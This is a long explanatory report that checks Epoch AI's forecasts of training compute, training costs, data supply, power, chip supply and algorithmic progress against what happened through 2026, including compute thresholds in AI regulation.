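# Epoch AI's forecasting record on compute, data, hardware and AI timelines

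## What does Epoch AI forecast, and has training compute grown as it projected?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that measures the inputs to artificial intelligence, such as computing power, data, chips and money, and projects how fast they will grow. It says it was founded in 2021, and it publishes databases of AI models, chips, data centers and test scores that anyone may download and reuse. Its best-known figures concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The counts run to dozens of digits, so they are written in shorthand, with 5e25 meaning a 5 followed by 25 zeros.

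The model database covers more than 3,700 systems, by Epoch AI's count. Most of the trend work uses a smaller set of "notable" models, which are highly cited, state of the art, widely used, costly to train or historically important. Few developers publish a compute figure, so Epoch's staff usually have to estimate one. If a developer gives the model's size and the amount of training text, they usually multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word), then by about six operations. Otherwise they can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Some developers disclose too little for either method. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes a search for models that might have passed that threshold,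 based on whether their test scores matched or beat those of the weakest model known to have passed it. This search makes a lab with unusually efficient methods look as if it used more compute than it did.

Epoch estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. If log10(compute) = a + b × year, compute grows by a factor of 10^b every year. A slope of 0.60 means 4x a year, or a doubling every six months, and a slope of 0.70 means 5x. Epoch refits the line to many random resamples of the data and reports the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. This range reflects the scatter of the points, but not systematic errors in the compute estimates or a change in the trend after the last data point.

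Epoch makes four kinds of statements about AI, and each needs a different test. A measured trend is a claim about the past. A conditional forecast is a claim about what follows if a trend continues or an event occurs, and it is wrong only if the condition holds and the result does not. A model output is the result of running a simulation on assumed inputs. A personal view is one staff member's guess, given to a journalist or in Epoch's newsletter, Gradient Updates, where signed pieces represent only the writer's views. These kinds can mix. When Epoch built a simulation of future model releases in 2025, it polled 13 of its staff and chose values for two inputs that were close to their average answer.

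### From "Three Eras" to 4-5x a year

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, in line with Moore's law. After deep learning took off, it doubled about every six months, or 4x a year. They also found a separate group of very large company models, beginning in late 2015, whose training compute started at a much higher level and doubled only about every ten months.

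Epoch AI re-estimated the growth of training compute in May 2024, with three times as many compute estimates. It found that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), so the main 2022 result held. The estimate for only the years since the 2022 paper was 4.4x, but its interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is too wide to confirm much.

Epoch also redefined a frontier model as any model among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. On this definition, frontier training compute had grown 5.3x a year since 2010. Growth slowed around 2018, after which the best estimate was 4.2x a year. That figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used most of their compute to simulate games. Both used far more compute than other models of their time, so including them raises the growth rate before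 2018 and lowers the rate since then to 3.3x a year. Epoch said it was not confident in its interpretation.

The change of definition matters for the forecasting record. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Extrapolating from there at the 2022 paper's ten-month doubling time gives about 6e24 FLOP for the largest model in December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that month, used about 5e25 by Epoch's estimate, nearly nine times as much. The 2022 paper's rate for notable models in general did hold up.

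To check its new figure, Epoch projected growth of 4x to 5x a year forward from GPT-3. This gave 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 (about 2e25), and 4e25 to 8e25 for Gemini Ultra's date. The fit is good, but Epoch estimated the rate from data that included both models. Using only data available before GPT-3, Epoch got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones. Over three and a half years, those rates lead to anywhere from about 2e25 to 3e26 FLOP, so a forecaster using the same method in 2020 would have been right, but only to within a fifteenfold range.

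Epoch advised treating growth of 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future training compute, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. A later Epoch report extended this trend to about 2e29 FLOP in 2030.

### What happened after Gemini Ultra

The baseline can now be tested against data that was not used to make it. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP in December 2023 gives 4.5e26 to 6.4e26 FLOP by July 2025 (this report's calculation, not Epoch's). Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used about 5e26 FLOP. That is within the projected range, so the forecast held for those 19 months.

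By September 2026 the same line had reached 2e27 to 4e27 FLOP. Yet Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run, alongside a headline growth rate of 5x a year since 2020. A newer figure, from October, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "nearly an octillion" operations, or just under 1e27. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays this figure from the New York Times, which based it on Epoch's estimates.

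| Date | Line at 4x a year | Line at 5x a year | Largest run, on Epoch's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5e25 (start) | 5e25 (start) | 5e25 (Gemini Ultra) |
| July 2025 | 4.5e26 | 6.4e26 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| September 2026 | 2.3e27 | 4.2e27 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| October 2026 | 2.5e27 | 4.8e27 | just under 1e27 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Even counting GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run used well under half the compute that the slower trend line implies. Training compute grew about 3x a year from Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed, or a lab has done a bigger run and not disclosed it.

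Secrecy is common. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that labs rarely share even their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, let alone the compute they used. The hardware for a larger run also existed, but only just. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or roughly 4e26 FLOP. A run of 2e27 FLOP would have taken up the whole site for about five months.

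Outsiders did suspect larger runs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated from hardware that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each took about 1e27 FLOP. In this estimate, a lab with 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in late 2025 might give 300 megawatts to one run, enough to power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together these chips perform 4e20 low-precision operations per second, and three months at 40% of peak speed gives 1.3e27 FLOP. Every step is reasonable, but the answer depends on how much of its computing the lab gave to the run, which no outsider knew.

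In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 1e26 FLOP, and some had used considerably less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, pointed out that Mythos and the related model Fable could have used more than 1e26 FLOP, since McCandlish's statement covered only "most" models. He still halved his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

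The slowdown looks real, though milder than Epoch's list suggested in September. OpenAI, Google or xAI could still have done an undisclosed run of 2e27 FLOP or more. But the only lab to comment gave information that lowered outside estimates, which makes it less likely that undisclosed runs have kept growth at 4x to 5x a year.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

The clearest early sign of a change was OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch estimates used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released only months earlier, in February 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

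Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two main reasons for their absence, drawing largely on Epoch analyst Josh You. One was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000, probably more. Such a run could have taken around half the company's chips for three months, while its products and experiments needed them too. The other was that post-training, the later stage in which a model practices on problems and learns to reason through them, was giving comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed, and Josh You believed OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. With competitors close behind, OpenAI chose to focus on post-training, which gave it a better product by the summer.

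Epoch's researchers saw this as a pause. Post-training was growing so fast that they thought it could not keep up the pace for much more than a year, after which large pretraining runs would become attractive again. They expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch researcher Josh You personally did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

Both predictions look sound so far. Epoch ranked Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which places GPT-4.5 below it. The October figure for GPT-6 Astra is about twice as high as Grok 4's, just short of 1e27. This check is weaker than it looks because it compares Epoch's predictions with Epoch's own estimate, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The estimate also covers all training, while both predictions were about pretraining.

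### More chips, better chips, longer runs

A training run can grow in three ways: the developer can use more chips, use faster ones, or let the run go on for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale this makes about 40% of the growth more chips, a third longer runs and the rest faster chips. (The three rates multiply to about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because the data for each factor has gaps in different places.)

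Longer training runs can add to compute growth only up to a point. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date gets more computing time by starting earlier, but commits the run to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L yields useful compute in proportion to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3x a year and computing speed per dollar improves 1.35x a year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, which agrees with Epoch's figure of 8.6 months. Epoch separately estimated that training runs for language models have lengthened 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

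If runs did stop lengthening and nothing else made up for it, growth would drop from 4.2x a year to about 3x. Growth since Gemini Ultra has been close to that, but the public evidence on run lengths does not support the conclusion that the limit arrived early. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days according to leaked data, and Epoch used 100 days as the starting point in another 2025 forecast, citing both GPT-4 and Grok 3, which were released two years apart. The biggest runs seem to have stayed well short of nine months without getting longer. That other forecast assumed in its middle case that run length would grow only about 13% a year, so a 100-day run would take some eight years to reach nine months. Epoch's estimates of how fast runs lengthen are inconsistent, and the date of 2027 deserves little weight. Competitive pressure to release models often, which Epoch itself mentions, is the simpler explanation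 for short runs.

### What training runs cost

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch and elsewhere estimated training cost by adding the energy for the final run to the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. By this measure the cost had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 3.1x), and they projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

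No lab has published costs that would show whether the billion-dollar training run has arrived on schedule, but a rough estimate is possible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by assuming a chip as fast as the H100, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining. At those rates, 1e27 FLOP costs between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the cost, perhaps considerably. But if GPT-6 Astra really took nearly 1e27 FLOP, the billion-dollar run has probably arrived on schedule or slightly early. A model under 1e26 FLOP would cost less than a tenth as much, which puts most of the 2026 Claude models well below $1 billion.

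The final training run is also a small part of what a lab spends on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The same calculation gives 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, based on filings from when the two Chinese developers went public in January 2026. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations could be higher.

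A lab's total computing can grow quickly while its largest training run does not, if the extra chips go to experiments. Epoch has begun to estimate this total, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents figures for all the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Growth in that total may now be a better measure of how fast AI is moving than the size of the largest run.

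### How many models pass a legal threshold

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP pose "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 1e26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed thresholds like these. Its simulation projects the largest training run each year from investment, hardware prices and run length. It then distributes the year's other models below that run, following the pattern seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold. Variants that share one pretraining run count as a single model.

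In the median case of Epoch's forecasting model, about 10 AI models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, the conservative case gave about 10 and the aggressive case about 80. The spread between the cases is a better guide to Epoch's confidence than the median figure.

A proper test needs a count at the end of 2026 under the same rules, which the labs' secrecy makes hard to produce. Indirect evidence suggests a low count. The median case assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year, but growth after Gemini Ultra was about 3x a year. It also assumed that several developers would work near the frontier of compute, and Epoch found that its early counts were highly sensitive to the number of such developers. Anthropic is one of the few developers that could have been expected to contribute many models above 1e26, but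 most of its 2026 models fall short of that threshold. The true figure could well be nearer to 10 than to 30.

Epoch concluded that a fixed threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, so regulators would need either more staff or a threshold that rises over time. It acknowledged that better algorithms would make models at any given level of compute more capable, but left that effect out of the simulation. That effect became the pressing issue in 2026. McCandlish argued, in a statement reported by 凤凰网, that a 1e26 threshold on its own can miss highly capable models, and said that Anthropic had recommended 1e25 for large developers since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 1e25 threshold would impose costs on smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that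 this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 1e27. His 1e27 figure fits the estimate for GPT-6 Astra but is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. A legal threshold that started at 1e26 in 2025 and rose with Epoch's trend would have reached 4e26 to 5e26 a year later, exempting most of those Claude models by a wide margin.

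## Have data, power or chip supply limited AI as Epoch AI expected?

Training runs can keep growing only while developers can find enough text, electricity and chips, and Epoch has published forecasts of when each might run short. In the oldest, from 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues projected how much text and how many images the internet would hold, and when demand from AI developers would catch up. They estimated demand from the past growth of training datasets and from how much data future computing budgets would require. They thought developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books, papers and well-edited web pages, before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060.

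Two years later, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that good text would last longer, until around 2028. They put the effective stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80% interval for when language models would use all of it was 2026 to 2032.

Two findings by other researchers explain most of the change. The 2022 estimate counted about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. There is also far more of it, so including it raised the estimated stock fivefold. Other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the estimate by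 another 2 to 5. Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion.

The date also depends on how labs use the text. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Labs often "overtrain" smaller models on more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B at about ten times the optimal ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2028 with no overtraining, until 2027 with fivefold overtraining and until 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

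### Did the text run out?

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast was roughly right about when demand for training data would pass its estimate of the supply, 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* reports that the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens by August 2024. Passing the estimate had little effect, because there was far more good text than the forecast had assumed.

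Training sets have grown since. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta about 40 trillion, including images, for Llama 4 Scout. Both are less than a seventh of the 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 estimate of the stock. The leading American labs do not disclose their figures, but they can be roughly estimated from training compute. At six operations per parameter per token and an optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 1e27 FLOP, as Epoch estimates, the optimal dataset would be about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. With Llama 3's tenfold overtraining it would be about 180 trillion. OpenAI would have had to overtrain about 27-fold to need the whole stock.

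The 2024 forecast therefore looks on course, but slower compute growth has probably pushed the most likely date back. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of 5e28 FLOP to use up the text in 2028. If the largest runs keep growing about 3x a year, as they have since Gemini Ultra, they will reach that size around 2030, which is still within the forecast's interval.

If text ran out, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Beyond that, labs would need synthetic data (text written by AI models), other kinds of data such as video, or methods that learn more from each token. The researchers expected these efforts to succeed because labs would put far more money into them as text became scarce.

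As of 2024, synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, so a developer can generate many solutions and keep the correct ones. The post-training behind the reasoning models of 2025 also relies on checkable answers. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to right answers, so it needs good problems and a way to check the answers more than it needs web pages. For a model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, the optimal dataset is at most 18 trillion tokens.

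The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that natural text will run out around the time compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029, and that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities a model already learned from text. If so, a shortage of text would eventually limit reasoning too. This is still untested, since no lab is known to have run out of natural text.

### What a training run in 2030 would need

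The August 2024 report on scaling covered four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a training run). Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that the chips and buildings would cost.

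| Constraint | Supply Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | (does not depend on supply) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

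An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The data range is wide because Epoch included images and video, and nobody knows how much text an image is worth as training data. Epoch's guesses ranged from 2 to 290 tokens per image. It left out synthetic data.

Power is the tightest constraint. Epoch based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power, or about 6 GW.

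Epoch expected American data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with about 30 GW of that for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that AI capacity and devoted 80% of it to one training run, the run would get about 8 GW, only a third more than it needs. Epoch's central estimate of chip supply was 100 million H100 equivalents, against a need for 20 million.

The problem with power was time rather than money, since Epoch put the cost of power in 2030 at about 40% of the cost of the chips. New transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and new power plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection.

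The training compute of the largest run would have to grow about 3.5x a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At the recent rate of 3x a year, it would reach about 1e29 FLOP. That shortfall would not refute Epoch AI's claim that a 2e29 FLOP run is feasible by then, because feasibility depends on whether there is enough power and enough chips for such a run.

### The latency wall

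The most distant of the four limits arises because training calculations must run in sequence. Each training step processes a batch of text, calculates how the model's parameters should change and updates them before the next step can begin. Within a step, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order, forward and then backward. More chips can share the work inside a layer, but they cannot start on a layer until the previous one is finished.

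Each calculation also takes a minimum time, however many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip. They allowed 9 microseconds to include communication between chips. In their simplified model, every layer needs four such multiplications per step, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step.

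Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The text in a batch serves to estimate which way the parameters should move, and once that estimate is accurate, more text adds little. In the formula the paper uses, the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

where b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the most that one step could achieve and b_noise measures how noisy the estimate is. With b equal to b_noise, a step achieves half the maximum. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the text buys less than twice the progress.

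A three-month training run has time for about 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. At 4 million tokens a step, the paper's usual assumption, the run can process about 9e15 tokens. A model sized to match that dataset would have about 4e14 parameters and take about 2e31 FLOP to train. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at roughly 1e31 FLOP. Halving the minimum time per step would double both the model and the dataset, and so quadruple the limit. Epoch's 2030 report assumed larger batches, longer runs and slower communication, and reached a similar range.

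A softer limit applies at a much smaller scale. When developers divide a job among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and spends more of its time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that with most 2024 hardware, chips would start to lose efficiency in runs above about 1e28 FLOP. The fastest links then available between servers would raise that to about 1e30. A run of 2e29 FLOP would therefore need unusually good networking or leave many chips partly idle. Hardware has since improved. Nvidia's standard 2024 server linked 8 chips closely, and its newer racks link 72.

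Neither limit can be tested yet, because the largest known training run is about a tenth of the size at which efficiency should start to fall. If the largest runs grow 3x a year, the first run of 1e28 FLOP would come in late 2028, about a year later than the paper's forecast.

### Power has arrived early at the largest sites

In 2024, Epoch forecast that a single data center campus would have 1 to 5 GW of power in 2030. A campus reached the low end about four years early. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site that draws on Epoch's database, gives 1.1 GW for the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would pass 5 GW around the start of 2028.

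The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, far faster than the waits for grid connections suggested. Not every project is moving quickly. Of the eight OpenAI "Stargate" sites in Epoch AI's data from June 2026, only the one in Abilene, Texas, had working chips.

The national total is closer to what Epoch expected. Its 2024 projection implied about 6.5 GW for AI in the United States by the end of 2025. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported Epoch's estimate that the AI chips sold worldwide needed more than 10 GW. If half of those chips were in the United States, as Epoch has assumed elsewhere, they needed a little over 5 GW.

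Epoch underestimated how fast individual labs would grow. Its figures implied that the best-supplied company would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives these numbers, along with OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI comes close to that forecast, it will be about three years ahead of Epoch's figures.

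Epoch returned to the question in 2025 with the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry. Their white paper, *Scaling Intelligence*, concluded that the largest training runs in 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 GW each. No training run has come close to that yet. One outside estimate puts a run of about 1e27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra, at 300 MW. From there, power use per run would have to grow 1.9x a year to reach 4 GW by 2030, or 2.7x a year to reach 16 GW. It had been more than doubling each year before the study, so the low end looks attainable, but the high end would require faster growth.

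### Chip supply is growing as fast as expected

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates imply that the computing power of newly made chips would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing power had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is in the upper half of the range, so this forecast is on course.

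Growth had been about 6x in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT. Epoch saw some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The supply of Google's chips is also growing fast. Shipments by Broadcom, which helps produce them, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

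The weak point of the 2030 report is its assumption that a lab could put 80% of its computing into one big training run. By 2025, Epoch AI estimated that power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving customers. If only a third of a 10 GW fleet goes to training, the largest run gets about 3.3 GW instead of 8 GW and can reach about 1e29 FLOP.

### The shortage of 2026

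AI companies did run short of computing power in 2026, but the immediate cause was customer demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic users were running into usage limits and outages because capacity had not kept up with demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as use of its coding assistant surged. Josh You noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

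In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10x. They based the supply figure on chip sales and measured performance, but the demand figure on rough proxies such as Google's token counts, which mix large and small models. They called their estimates highly uncertain, though usage limits and rising prices are consistent with a shortage.

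A shortage like this limits training indirectly, because chips being used to serve customers aren't available to train the next model. It does not show whether Epoch was right that power would become a limit before chips did. If power were the tighter limit, new chips should be sitting in storage until there was power to run them. At CoreWeave, a large cloud provider, the time between receiving chips and earning revenue from them fell from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by year's end. This is only one company, but it suggests that chips were at least as scarce as power.

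Financing was the other worry of 2026. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson examined the $50 billion building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. He traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders had since committed to the program. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt for chips, which pays 5.75% interest or less, while the riskiest part has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Debt for a data center at Lake Mariner pays 7.75%, which Hutcheson thinks partly reflects the risk of construction delays. He concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

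However, executives from three smaller cloud companies described capital as the main bottleneck on a panel hosted by The Information. Both accounts may be right. Anthropic could borrow cheaply because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the losses, while a company without such backers has to pay more or wait. Even the five largest cloud and internet companies are stretched. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that their investment was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

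Money could become the tighter limit later in the decade. Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply, and for supply to quadruple each year, the industry's investment would have to more than double annually from about $1 trillion. Josh You thought this possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

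## How well did Epoch AI estimate progress in chips, algorithms and capabilities?

Epoch AI's compute forecasts depend partly on how much computing speed a dollar buys. The results labs get from that computing depend on how efficiently they use it. Since 2022, Epoch has estimated how fast both are improving. It has also tried to predict test scores, which is harder because capability has no natural unit.

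### What a dollar of chips buys

In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip most AI runs on) released between 2006 and 2021. Across the whole sample, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, growing about 32% a year. Among the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years, growing about 40% a year.

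That study measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks work well with rounded numbers, so developers have moved to shorter numbers and to circuits called tensor cores, which multiply grids of numbers. Epoch's 2023 hardware study estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was roughly ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to a summary on the website of ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier. A trend fitted to 32-bit speeds leaves out this speedup. Chip makers have since gone down to 8 and 4 bits, which leaves little room to shorten numbers further.

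Epoch AI's current estimate, *Chip performance per dollar*, divides the total speed of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), faster than the 2022 study found for either group of GPUs, though 40% is still within the interval. The new measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers used, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement. For developers who can use shorter numbers, performance per dollar grew faster than 49% a year.

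Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On their own, these three years would be weak evidence because they include only one big change of generation, but a longer comparison gives the same overall rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times faster. Speed per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years, although part of this gain came from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

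Physics will eventually limit these gains. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how efficient chips could become using CMOS, the transistor design in nearly all processors. CMOS chips lose energy mainly by switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current through transistors that are off. The researchers estimated the least energy each of these could take per operation, starting from Landauer's principle that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7e15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

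If efficiency doubled every two years, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. Nothing that happened by 2026 tests this limit, and it is too far off to affect Epoch's forecasts for 2030, which assumed only a fourfold gain from more efficient chips.

### Why FLOP/s understates recent progress

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, so they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The 2023 hardware study found that memory capacity and memory speed had each doubled about every four years, while computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years.

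Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this measure, capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. FLOP/s alone therefore now understates progress in running agents, though it probably overstated that progress in the years when memory lagged behind.

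Epoch had earlier estimated the growth in serving capacity at 3.4x a year. The new figure is higher, which also makes the compute shortage of 2026 look a little less severe, but it is still far below the roughly 10x growth in demand.

### Separating better methods from more compute

New models usually combine better training methods with more compute, so comparing an old model with a new one does not show how much each contributed. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, addressed this for programs that recognize images. They fitted an equation in which a model's accuracy depends on its "effective" compute and a similar term for data:

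effective compute (log) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

The ratio of the two coefficients, 0.159 to 0.154, is 1.03, so a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^1.03, or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every eight months. The paper's own estimate is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

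Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit for past progress among methods, compute and data by switching each from old to new, one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. Between AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, and a large vision model called ViT-H/14, methods and compute each account for about 44% of the improvement and data for 12%.

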